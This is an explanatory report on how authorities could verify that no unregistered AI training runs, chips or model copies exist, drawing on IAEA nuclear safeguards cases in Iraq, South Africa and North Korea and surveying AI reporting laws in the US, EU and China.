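# Verifying that no unregistered AI training runs or model copies exist

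## What a registry shows and what it leaves open

An AI registry is an official list of AI models, the training runs that produce them, or the chips and clusters used to build and run them. Owners must declare what they hold to the public authority that keeps the list. Some laws already require developers to report their largest training runs, and several draft treaties would also have states register hardware. Registries are usually meant to inform a government about the most powerful systems, or to let rival governments check that each keeps to an agreed limit.

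An authority can check a registry entry by entry. Suppose it lists 400 training runs, the computations that turn data into a model. Inspectors compare the logs for all 400 with the machines and find every entry true. They now know that 400 runs took place as described, but they still have no evidence about whether there was a 401st.

### What could be missing

An AI chip is a processor that does enormous numbers of multiplications and additions at once. People commonly measure a mixed stock of chips in H100-equivalents, after Nvidia's H100 chip. A cluster is a set of chips connected so that they can work on one task, and a data center is a building that houses one or more clusters. A training run on a cluster produces a file of numbers, called the weights, and anyone who has that file can run the model. Each stored set of weights is a model copy, and a running copy is an instance.

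Chips, data centers, training runs and model copies can go unregistered in different ways. A chip is a physical object made in a factory. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* recommends verifying computing power largely because inspectors can count and locate hardware, while data and algorithms are easy to copy. A data center is large, hot and fixed in place. A training run is an event, and once it ends, the chips can be used for other work and only records, people's memories and the weights remain. A model copy is a file, so it can be duplicated without manufacturing anything.

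One kind of gap in a registry does not imply another. An unregistered training run can take place inside a registered data center, and an unregistered data center may only run weather forecasts. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, therefore treat unauthorized data centers and unauthorized training runs as two violations with partly different remedies. Satellite images can reveal a building and its cooling equipment, but finding out what the machines inside have been computing requires auditing training records, questioning staff or reading data off the chips.

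### Correctness and completeness

A declaration is correct if every entry is true, and complete if it omits nothing that should have been declared. The terms come from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-affiliated body that inspects civil nuclear material, which was slow to reflect the difference in its practice. Richard Hooper (2003), in the IAEA's *The changing nature of safeguards*, recalls that inspectors used to verify the correctness of a state's first report and then go location by location, tacitly assuming the report was complete. The agency now issues two grades of conclusion. For 2024, it found that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 states, but for 61 others it could conclude this only about declared material (Nuclear Engineering International, *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*).

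Checking the entries more thoroughly does not show whether the registry is complete. Inspectors who choose their visits from the list cannot choose a run that is not on it, however many visits they make. An honest developer with 400 runs and a dishonest one with 401 can submit the same list and pass the same inspections. An inspector at a registered site may find an invoice for chips that went somewhere else. The invoice would be evidence about whether the registry is complete, but the accuracy of the site's entry would not.

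The definition includes only what "should have been declared." Registries have size thresholds, so an unreported run below the threshold is not a gap, and a claim that a registry is complete applies only to runs above that size.

### Four things to verify

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, took the IAEA's pair of terms as their starting point and worked out what an inspector would have to establish about AI. They limit themselves to large-scale use, by which they mean thousands of high-end chips working for several months. Their scheme has two halves, one for declared and one for undeclared use, and each half splits again:

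- **1.A:** The declared work took place as declared. A developer who reports training one model and in fact trained another fails here.
- **1.B:** The declared models, data and code have the properties that the rules require. This catches the developer who reports honestly and breaks the rules anyway, perhaps hoping that nobody reads the report closely.
- **2.A:** The known clusters did no large piece of work beyond what their owners declared.
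- **2.B:** Nobody has a large cluster outside the declarations, including a large number of chips scattered over many places.

If all four hold, no large violation can have occurred. 2.A and 2.B both concern completeness, but they require quite different work. Under 2.A, the inspector knows where the chips are and can see them, but still has to establish what they were doing earlier. Power meters, logs or network monitors might show this. Under 2.B, the inspector doesn't know where to look. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that if this part fails, the authority monitors only the computing power that its owners choose to show.

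Success at one does little to make up for failure at the other. Suppose inspectors would catch 95% of undeclared runs in known data centers but find only 30% of secret data centers. A developer who wants to cheat and can afford either route will build the secret data center, so the chance of catching that developer is about 30%. Baker and colleagues give the general rule that the overall chance of detection is roughly that of the weakest subgoal. But they note that secrecy may cost so much that a violator accepts a riskier route, and that a violator may combine several small evasions, such as some unreported hours in a registered cluster and a modest cluster elsewhere. They suggest a buffer against such combinations, for example setting the threshold for each subgoal at half the size that counts as a violation overall.

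Rules differ in how much of this they require. A cap on how many chips a company may own requires only 2.B, since what the chips do doesn't matter. A duty to perform some task, such as serving customers the model they pay for, requires only 1.A. Prohibitions require completeness, because a claim like "No one has trained a model above this size" covers everything that happened, including anything that went unrecorded.

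### Counting from an independent total

One way to support a negative statement of this kind is to know how many items there ought to be. The balance is then simple:

made − destroyed − registered = unaccounted

If factories made 1,000,000 chips, owners scrapped 50,000 and the registry contains 900,000, then 50,000 are unaccounted for. This calculation doesn't require knowing where the missing chips are. If the figures are right, the remainder is an upper limit on how many chips could be hidden. The limit is usually loose, because the remainder also includes chips in warehouses, chips that broke without anyone recording it, and clerical errors.

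What a registry shows depends on where its figures come from, and the count of Iraq's missiles in the 1990s is a good example of what can go wrong. After the 1991 Gulf War, a United Nations commission had to establish that Iraq had given up its long-range missiles. Iraq had imported 819 of them from the Soviet Union, and by 1997 the inspectors could account for 817, according to the Federation of American Scientists, so the case looked nearly closed.

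Yet in February 1999 the British government told Parliament that Iraq might still have a small number of such missiles (Hansard, 1999). Iraq had made missile components of its own, which were never part of the 819. It had also destroyed some missiles without inspectors present, and might have taken parts out of them first. So the figure for "made" was too low by an unknown amount, and the figure for "destroyed" was open to doubt. In a United Nations report the month before, the inspectors had cautioned that many of their balances relied on totals Iraq had declared, not all of which they had verified. Such a balance tests whether the declared figures agree with one another, so it cannot reveal that the total was understated from the beginning.

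Serial numbers make the method stronger because they let an inspector match items one by one, so an item listed twice can't offset a missing one, as it can in a bare count. After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for prohibited weapons, recovered an Iraqi file with the serial number and fate of all 819 missiles. Iraq had reportedly never shown it to the UN. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a registry that would track each AI chip by a unique identifier from factory to destruction, and compares it to the bookkeeping of nuclear material.

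Chips suit this method well because few factories can make them, but the accounting is far from complete. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million leading AI chips to a company. Training runs don't come from factories, but they can be limited by chip capacity, since a given set of chips can do only a fixed amount of work in a month. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could prove that it had not trained a model above some limit. The developer would let a verifier confirm all its workloads and show that together they use the full capacity of its data centers. This is called compute accounting, and it applies the same balance to arithmetic operations instead of objects. It covers only known chips, so it helps with 2.A but not 2.B. Model copies have no comparable total, since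 anyone who holds the weights can make another copy.

### What an empty search is worth

Without a trustworthy total, the alternative is to search for unregistered runs and copies. A search that finds nothing is evidence only to the extent that it would have found something had it been there. Veterinary scientists have worked on this problem for about four decades, because a country that wants to export cattle may have to show that it is free of a disease. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*, note that absolute proof would require a perfect test on every animal, which no one can carry out. Testing can therefore establish only a probability that the country is free of the disease.

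Let p be the chance, before anyone searches, that something is hidden. Let d be the chance that the search would find it if it were there. Then

P(nothing hidden | nothing found) = (1 − p) / ((1 − p) + p(1 − d))

Suppose inspectors know equally little about 100 countries, 20 of which have a secret data center, so p = 0.2. A good search, with d = 0.7, exposes 14 of the 20 and misses 6. It finds nothing in 86 countries, the 80 honest ones and the 6 it missed, so a country where it finds nothing has an 80 in 86 chance of being honest, or 93%. A poor search, with d = 0.3, misses 14, and the chance is 80 in 94, or 85%. Inspectors who visit only registered sites have d = 0 for a secret one, so the chance stays at 80%.

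The calculation leaves out false alarms, which is reasonable if investigators follow up every suspicious finding until they confirm or dismiss it, as is usual with a rare disease. The calculation's two inputs are harder to justify than this omission.

Nobody can measure p. *Combining information from surveys of several species* estimated whether Sweden, Finland and mainland Norway were free of a tapeworm that foxes carry. It set p at 0.5 to avoid assuming anything in advance, although none of the three countries had ever recorded the parasite. With p = 0.5, the good search in the example gives 77% confidence and the poor one 59%. Two governments can therefore agree on what a search did and still disagree in good faith about whether it should reassure them. A government that faces a rival with a record of cheating starts with a higher p and needs a much better search to reach the same confidence.

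Combining several mediocre searches can raise d. If the searches are independent, the combined chance of detection is 1 minus the product of their chances of failure. Three searches with d = 0.3 each would together find a hidden site 66% of the time, which raises the confidence in the first example from 85% to 92%.

Independence is a larger assumption here than it is for cattle, because someone hiding a data center can deliberately pick a site that the search is likely to miss. A single precaution can also defeat several methods. Wasil and colleagues mention building underground and pumping the waste heat into a large body of water, which would hide a site from aircraft about as well as from satellites. Repeating the same survey next year adds little if the site escaped this year for a reason that still holds. The value of d should be the chance of finding a site whose owner knows how the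 search works, which is probably well below the rate at which the same method finds data centers that nobody is trying to hide.

The value of d for a given search also depends on the size of the target, because large things are easier to find than small ones. Epidemiologists therefore fix in advance the lowest level of infection that the search must be able to detect, which they call the design prevalence. A Danish study of a cattle virus, *Evaluation of temporal surveillance system sensitivity and freedom from bovine viral diarrhea*, assessed the same surveillance program at two design prevalences. It used 0.2% of herds to support the claim that infection was rare, and 0.02% to support the claim that the country was free of it. Similarly, a government might have good grounds for ruling out a hidden cluster above 10,000 H100s, but very little basis for ruling out one above 100.

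### Turning a limit into chips and days

How small a cluster inspectors need to find depends on what it could do, which simple arithmetic can estimate. The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it uses. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out two ways to estimate that total.

The first starts from the model. For the usual kind of large language model,

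FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers in the model's weights, and tokens are the word fragments it trains on. The 6 is there because each token takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct it. One of the Commission's examples has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens would take about 10^25 FLOP, which several proposals use as the compute threshold above which a rule applies.

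The second way starts from the hardware. Multiply the number of chips by their speed, by the time they ran and by their utilization, the share of top speed that they reach in practice. Rearranged to give the time,

time = FLOP / (chips × speed × utilization)

An H100 has a top speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At 40% utilization, 1,000 of them perform about 4 × 10^17 operations per second, so a run of 10^25 FLOP takes 25 million seconds, or about 290 days. Other sizes follow in proportion:

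| H100s, at 40% utilization | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 290 days | 8 years | 80 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

No row in the table marks a natural boundary, because a smaller cluster can usually do the same job if its owner is willing to wait. This is one reason Baker and colleagues decline to name an exact size for "large-scale". The 50,000 unaccounted chips in the earlier example could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in six days. A hundred chips could not complete it within any useful time, but they might well be enough to run a finished model. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) therefore concludes that overseeing the use of models, and not only their training, would require monitoring virtually all clusters.

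Inspectors can also use the two formulas as a cross-check, computing the size of a run from the declared model and again from the chips and days. In practice the results will agree only roughly. The European Commission accepts estimates within a 30% margin of error, and it lets developers leave out recomputation, which means calculating some intermediate results twice to save memory. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give the example of a run that its owner declares at 10^25 FLOP while the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. The owner has done nothing wrong, but an inspector who cannot tell recomputation from other work could not rule out a second, secret run half the size of the first.

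The chips in the table do not have to be in one building. Developers can spread a run over many small sites, each much harder to spot than a single large one, so a run can be missing from the registry even if no large data center is. However, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), a scattered configuration needs more hardware in total than a central cluster would for the same run. Spreading out therefore makes a search less likely to succeed but leaves more chips missing from the count.

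## Nuclear safeguards and the search for undeclared facilities

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has counted nuclear material for about half a century and searched for hidden nuclear sites for about thirty years. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, almost every state without nuclear weapons promised not to make them and agreed to let the IAEA check. These checks, called safeguards, at first covered little beyond what states declared.

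Safeguards track uranium and plutonium rather than weapons, because this material is the hardest part of a bomb to get. Natural uranium has to go through enrichment, which raises the share of the isotope U-235. Plutonium forms in reactor fuel while the reactor runs, and a chemical process called reprocessing separates it out.

### Accounting for declared material

Each state reports its nuclear sites and how much material they hold. Inspectors then check the books of each site much as an auditor would check a warehouse:

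opening stock + received − shipped − closing stock = material unaccounted for

The difference between a plant's records and its measured stock is rarely zero, even when nothing has been stolen. Some uranium stays in the pipes, and every measurement has an error. A plant that handles 5,000 kg a year and measures it to within 1% could be off by 50 kg. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", its estimate of the amount needed for one weapon, which is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of U-235 in highly enriched uranium. Critics think a weapon could need far less. Inspectors therefore also use seals and cameras. If a seal is intact and the camera recorded nobody, they can rely on the last count.

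A thief could take a lot of nuclear material from a few containers or a little from many. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how inspectors guard against both. They make quick, rough measurements of many containers, which would expose a nearly empty one, and precise measurements of a random sample. If someone has taken a little material from one in ten containers in a large store, a random sample of 29 has a 95% chance of including at least one that was tampered with. The IAEA aims for a 90 to 95% chance of detection for the most sensitive material. In 2025 it carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, used nearly 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

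Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a site under these safeguards. The accounting may well have deterred diversion, but a state that could build a secret site had no need to divert material from a safeguarded one.

### Iraq

Before the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA's knowledge of Iraq came from twice-yearly inspections of the Tuwaitha research center near Baghdad. Inspectors saw two reactors, a small storage facility and a laboratory-scale fuel plant. After the war they returned with much wider powers. The Washington Institute quotes the head of the inspection team, Dimitri Perricos, on the surprise of finding a whole area of Tuwaitha that safeguards inspectors had never entered. Iraq had done most of its secret development work there.

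In April 1991, after losing the Gulf War, Iraq submitted a declaration that listed 23 buildings at Tuwaitha. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the declaration left out the uranium enrichment plants at Tarmiya and Sharqat and the weapons development site at Al Atheer.

The inspectors had missed all this because their agreement with Iraq directed them to declared material. Baker collects experts' explanations for this design, which they support with little evidence. Negotiators around 1970 assumed that national intelligence agencies would spot a secret plant and report it. The negotiators also doubted that most states could build all the necessary facilities on their own, thought governments would never accept inspectors going wherever they wanted, and knew of no good way for the IAEA to find hidden sites. The first assumption failed in Iraq, and the others were out of date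 by then, but no one had revised the agreements.

A later IAEA article argues that inspectors with the powers the agency has since gained would have prevented most of the secret work at Tuwaitha. This is easy to believe for buildings next to the ones they were visiting, but someone would first have had to suggest looking at a separate site such as Tarmiya.

### South Africa

South Africa joined the treaty in July 1991, and the IAEA's member states asked the agency to verify that the country's declared inventory was complete. South Africa had been enriching uranium for years without full inspection, so inspectors had to work out how much its plants could have produced and check whether the declaration accounted for all of it.

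The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) describes the inquiry. The pilot enrichment plant at Pelindaba had made highly enriched uranium from January 1978 to November 1989, with a stoppage of about two years. Inspectors examined its production registers, its records of which sections were running, and its electricity consumption. Enrichment takes a lot of power, so undeclared production should leave electricity records that don't match the declared output. The inspectors also calculated a balance for U-235, since all the U-235 that enters a plant must come out in either the enriched product or the leftover depleted uranium.

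The report describes an "apparent discrepancy" in the material balance at both of the country's enrichment plants and suggests that poor bookkeeping may explain it. At the pilot plant, managers had measured the valuable product carefully but had no formal measurement program for the depleted uranium, which was worth little to them. The other records agreed with one another and with the declared production over fifteen years. The team also visited sites of its own choosing, including an air force target range in the Kalahari Desert. It reported finding "no evidence" that the inventory was incomplete.

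Some of the evidence for this conclusion is thin. The electricity data began only in 1980, so they do not cover the first year and a half of highly enriched production. Safeguards agreements required operators to keep records for only five years, and the older ones survived by luck. South Africa also withheld the shipping papers for some imported uranium to keep its foreign suppliers secret, so the figure for uranium input depended partly on its own statements.

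Six months after the report, President F. W. de Klerk announced that South Africa had once had a nuclear deterrent. *Nuclear verification in South Africa* (von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, 1995) recounts that the program involved seven nuclear devices and that the country later dismantled it. The IAEA added weapons experts to its team and widened the inquiry to the former weapons program.

The 1992 report had not mentioned any weapons, but the announcement didn't show that the report's count was wrong. The uranium from the dismantled devices was presumably back in the stock that inspectors had measured. A complete inventory can still fail to show what its owner did with the material a few years earlier, just as a complete chip registry can fail to show a past training run.

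### North Korea

In May 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated a small quantity of plutonium from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors sampled this plutonium and the waste from the same process.

Reprocessing splits used fuel into plutonium and waste, and the mix of isotopes in each depends on how long the fuel was in the reactor. Plutonium and waste from the same batch should be consistent with each other and with the reactor's declared history. By July the results showed that they were not. Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, told the UN Security Council that the plutonium and the waste were "like two gloves which don't match" (IAEA, 1993). There had to be other waste that matched the plutonium and other plutonium that matched the waste. The analysis suggested several reprocessing operations instead of one, but did not show whether the missing plutonium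 amounted to grams or kilograms.

The United States then gave the agency satellite pictures of two suspicious sites. Inspectors had already visited one and seen a one-storey building containing military equipment. Pictures taken during construction showed a lower floor, which landscaping had since buried. At the other site, somebody had put earth over what looked like a waste store, erased the road to it and planted trees.

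Blix explained that the agency was looking for waste because a few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic meters of waste, enough to fill three large shipping containers. Looking for an unavoidable by-product often works better than looking for the hidden thing itself, and people look for a data center's power supply and cooling for the same reason.

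In February 1993 the IAEA formally requested a special inspection of both sites. North Korea replied that they were military and objected to the agency's use of information from a third party. In March it announced that it would leave the treaty. The formal notice of non-compliance, the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), states that the agency could not confirm the "correctness and completeness" of the declaration. A few samples had shown within months of the first inspection that the declaration was incomplete, but nobody could find out how much was missing without access to the sites.

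The samples were stronger evidence than South Africa's paperwork. A government with enough time can rewrite its ledgers until they are consistent, but changing the isotopes in a tank of waste to fit a false history is much harder, particularly when the government doesn't know which measurements the laboratory will make.

### What the Additional Protocol added

After Iraq, the IAEA found that its existing agreements already allowed some measures it had not been using, such as taking samples from the area around a site. Other measures required new legal powers, so in 1997 its board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a template for a further agreement that each state may adopt. The IAEA reports that 144 states had one in force by June 2025.

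The protocol requires states to declare much more, including uranium mines, the other buildings on a nuclear site, and workshops that make enrichment equipment but hold no uranium. This makes a secret program harder to run because there is more to hide. An undeclared centrifuge workshop is a violation even if there is no uranium in it. Finding one also gives inspectors good reason to suspect a secret enrichment plant, since a state with a peaceful program would usually have no reason not to declare the workshop.

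Inspectors can visit the additional declared places with 24 hours' notice. They can also ask to take samples almost anywhere else in the country, but a state that says it cannot provide access may offer a nearby location or some other means instead.

Environmental sampling can be as simple as wiping a cloth over a surface and having a laboratory look for particles of uranium or plutonium. Baker reports that inspectors sampled three suspected sites in Iran and found man-made uranium particles at all of them. Such evidence can be useful long after the nuclear activity took place. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) links three locations where Iran has failed to explain undeclared material or activities to a secret program that ran until the early 2000s.

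The IAEA looks for leads on where to take samples by buying satellite images, more than 2,800 of them in 2025 according to Xinhua, and reading open sources. But Baker concludes that tips from national intelligence agencies appear irreplaceable, and that the IAEA has no process of its own for finding undeclared sites that is nearly as thorough as its work at declared ones. A government usually identifies a suspicious site using its own spies and satellites, and the inspectors then provide a finding that other governments will believe. This only works when an intelligence agency has noticed the site and is willing to share what it knows.

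### The broader conclusion

For a state with both a full safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol, the IAEA may eventually reach the higher of its two grades of conclusion, which it calls the broader conclusion. This is the finding that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities", including any undeclared material.

According to a summary by Japan's atomic energy research agency, JAEA, this conclusion rests on two negative findings: the IAEA found no indication that the state diverted declared material, and no indication of undeclared material or activities. The IAEA attaches no probability to the second finding, although it has a numerical target for declared sites.

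The agency reached the broader conclusion for 75 of 138 eligible states for 2025, according to the Egyptian news site El Balad. For the other 63, it could vouch only for declared material while it continued to check for undeclared material. Baker reports that evaluations were unfinished for 60 of 132 states in 2021, nearly the same proportion.

Inspectors can also lose track of material that a state has declared. Four governments noted in a joint statement, FCDO's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), that Iran had kept inspectors out of its most sensitive sites for a year. As a result, the IAEA could no longer account for 440 kg of highly enriched uranium that Iran had declared.

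### The track record

Baker reviewed three kinds of arms control: safeguards against the spread of nuclear weapons, the American treaties with the Soviet Union and Russia that limit missiles and bombers, and the bans on nuclear tests. In each, the strongest verification system in wide use has no known major failure. Weaker, earlier systems did fail. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities under the older safeguards without the IAEA noticing. But no state has acquired nuclear weapons while party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

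The Additional Protocol's good record is based on very few cases. Baker calls the protocol "nearly untested" because Iran is the only state known to have apparently pursued nuclear weapons while under one. Inspectors did discover undeclared activities there, but a system that catches only half of violators would still have a 50% chance of a perfect record after one attempt. The lack of other attempts might mean that states expect to be caught, or that few of them wanted weapons in those years.

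A violation that nobody discovered would also be missing from the record. Baker doubts there are many, because states that build nuclear weapons usually want their rivals to know, and old secrets often come out after a change of leadership, as happened in South Africa. This is less reassuring for AI, because a company or government could use a secretly trained model to write software or analyze intelligence for years and gain nothing by announcing it.

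### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could detect underground explosions but couldn't always tell them from earthquakes, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of doubtful cases. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven, according to an article in War on the Rocks.

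A made-up example shows what was at stake in the choice between three and seven inspections a year. Suppose that instruments record 70 unclassifiable tremors a year, one of which is a secret test, and that inspectors choose among them at random. Seven visits have a 10% chance of finding the test, and three have about a 4% chance. Over ten years with one secret test a year, seven visits a year would catch at least one test with a probability of 65%, and three with a probability of 35%. Real inspectors would do better by picking the most suspicious tremors. Still, neither number of visits makes detection close to certain, and there is no threshold between three and seven at which a ban becomes verifiable.

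A seismologist could estimate these percentages but couldn't say which was good enough. The article describes both numbers as political judgments about how much doubt a government should accept. More inspections would have given the Americans more assurance, but also more chances to spy. The two sides also disagreed on other matters and never agreed on a full ban. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, which would have needed inspectors on the ground.

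Governments negotiating over AI could similarly limit a ban to training runs so large that they would be hard to hide. They would then have to accept that smaller runs might go undetected.

### From uranium to chips

Some methods that work for uranium would not work for AI. Uranium leaves particles on walls and floors that a laboratory can identify years later. Chips leave no such residue, so swabbing an empty hall would not reveal what the machines there computed. A secret enrichment plant is also hard to explain innocently, while a large cluster may be doing commercial work, weather forecasting or military analysis. *War on the Rocks* describes a related problem with biological weapons, where the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. Inspectors who found an undeclared cluster would therefore have much more left to establish than if they had found an undeclared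 centrifuge hall.

The amount of computation that inspectors must look for also falls over time, because better training methods let developers get the same abilities from less of it. A cluster that was too small to matter when a treaty came into force may be large enough a few years later. A nuclear agency, by contrast, can use the same threshold for decades, because the amount of plutonium in a bomb has a physical minimum.

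In other respects, chips are easier to verify than nuclear material. Inspectors can count them exactly, without the measurement error that left South Africa's nuclear material balance unresolved, although measuring how much computation the chips did would reintroduce error. Thousands of AI chips are also harder to hide than enough plutonium for a bomb, which fits in a small box, because they need a large building and a great deal of power.

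The biggest advantage of counting chips is that it can begin at the factory. Few companies make advanced chips, so an authority with access to their factories could count each chip before anyone could hide it. South Africa's uranium came partly from gold mines, and the full safeguards rules on reporting and inspection did not apply to material at that early stage. For chips shipped before the counting began, the authority would still face the problem inspectors had in South Africa.

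Baker's conclusion is cautiously optimistic, but covers only large-scale training on specialized chips. The obstacles to verification look manageable by the standards of nuclear arms control, provided that engineers find affordable ways to check chips without exposing their users' secrets, and that governments set up an initial system early, even an incomplete one, with powers they can extend quickly. The older safeguards agreements lacked this flexibility. Each state had to adopt a new agreement to close the gap that Iraq had exposed, and more than thirty years after the Gulf War some still have not.

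## Laws that require developers to report large training runs

Laws on AI training start with what the owner declares, as the early nuclear safeguards did. Six of these laws come closest to creating a registry of training runs.

| Law | In force | Threshold | What developers must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 to January 2025 | 10^26 FLOP | Training plans, test results, location of large clusters |
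| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | 10^25 FLOP | Notice within two weeks |
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | 10^26 FLOP, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Safety framework, incident reports, summaries of risk from internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | As in California | Company registration, safety framework, incident reports |
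| Illinois's SB 315 | From January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Similar to the other two states, with yearly audits from 2028 |
| China's measures on generative AI services | Since August 2023 | None in FLOP | Security assessment and filing of public services |

Only the American order and the EU's AI Act require information about training runs themselves. The other four cover companies or services, so even a complete list compiled under one of them could omit a training run.

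### The American order and what followed it

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry. Any company training a model using more than 10^26 FLOP, or planning to, had to describe the work, explain how it protected the weights and report the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower.

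The order required owners of large clusters to report the clusters' location and computing power. This might have helped expose an unreported run, because a government that knows where the big clusters are can ask each owner what they have been computing. But the threshold was 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s at top speed. Half that many chips could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in two months. Their owner would have had to report the run but not the cluster, so if the run went unreported, the government would have had no record of the cluster that might lead it to ask.

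In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed to make the reports quarterly. A company that had reported once would have had to confirm in later quarters that it had nothing new to report. This would have made omitting a run riskier, because silence is easier to excuse as an oversight than a signed statement that there was no run. The department had not finished the rule when President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

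Federal oversight has since been largely voluntary. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes agreements that let a Commerce Department center test models before their release. In August 2026 the administration completed a voluntary framework for the most advanced models, defined by what they can do. The Center for American Progress reports that the administration declined to publish the framework, so outsiders cannot tell whether it includes questions about training runs. Fortune (2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objecting to "secret, voluntary rules".

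The most prominent of these arrangements is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on September 29, 2026 with the leaders of Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that it is one page long. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the accord's four commitments: each company will monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee receive the reports.

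None of the four commitments requires a company to disclose a training run to the government or the public. An outside auditor might come across an unannounced model, but the auditor's reports go to the company's own board. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord is voluntary, though its text raises the possibility of later laws. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

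### Three American states

California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP, but it does not make them report the run. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. This duty is unusual because it covers models that the public never sees. But the developer writes the summary, so a developer that wanted to hide a model could leave it out.

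New York has opened registration for large developers before the RAISE Act takes effect, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The authority could fairly easily check the list for missing companies, since a company with that much revenue is hard to overlook. The list would not show how many runs each company had done.

The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes SB 315 as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. An auditor can compare a company's computing bills with its list of models, and might find a training run that the company did not report. This depends on what the auditor has to examine, because an audit of whether a company follows its safety framework could easily cover only the models that the company chose to discuss.

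### China's filing system

Companies in China that offer the public a generative AI service able to influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file the service with the authorities. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, publishes the names of filed services. It had listed 302 by the end of 2024 and 346 three months later.

The size of the training run does not affect whether a company must file. A company must file for a popular chatbot that uses a small model but not for a very large model still in research, because the measures exempt developers that offer no service to the Chinese public. Among services that must file, omissions are fairly easy to spot. Since 2024, apps have had to display the name and filing number of the model they use, so an official or a competitor can notice a chatbot that doesn't show them.

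### The European Union's notification duty

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Article 52* gives the developer two weeks to notify the Commission after the model crosses the threshold or it becomes known that it will. A developer who plans months of work on thousands of chips will usually know before the run starts, so the duty to notify can apply long before the model is finished.

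If a developer doesn't report a model, the Commission can designate it once it "becomes aware" of the model, but the law doesn't guarantee that it will. DATUREX's *Recital 113*, which reproduces an explanatory passage of the Act, mentions monitoring by the Commission's AI Office and alerts from a scientific panel. The panel of 60 independent experts has already met, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as its number of users and its access to tools, which are easiest to observe after the model's release.

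The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it current. In an overview of its new powers, the Commission states that the AI Office has received information from developers since 2025, but does not give the number of notifications (European Commission). Without that number, outsiders can't compare how many models developers have reported with how many they should have reported.

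They can do so for another duty in the same law, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), researchers at the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin looked for these summaries when the Commission gained the power to impose fines. They found 39 and judged that another 20 should have existed, so about a third were missing. Later that month, the AI Office sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had published no summary, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

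Some of the 20 may not be violations. The researchers found a summary for OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Luna but none for GPT 5.6 Sol, and they acknowledge that the law may not require a second summary if Sol builds on Luna. A registry of training runs would have the same problem, because developers often continue training an existing model and someone must decide when the result counts as a new model.

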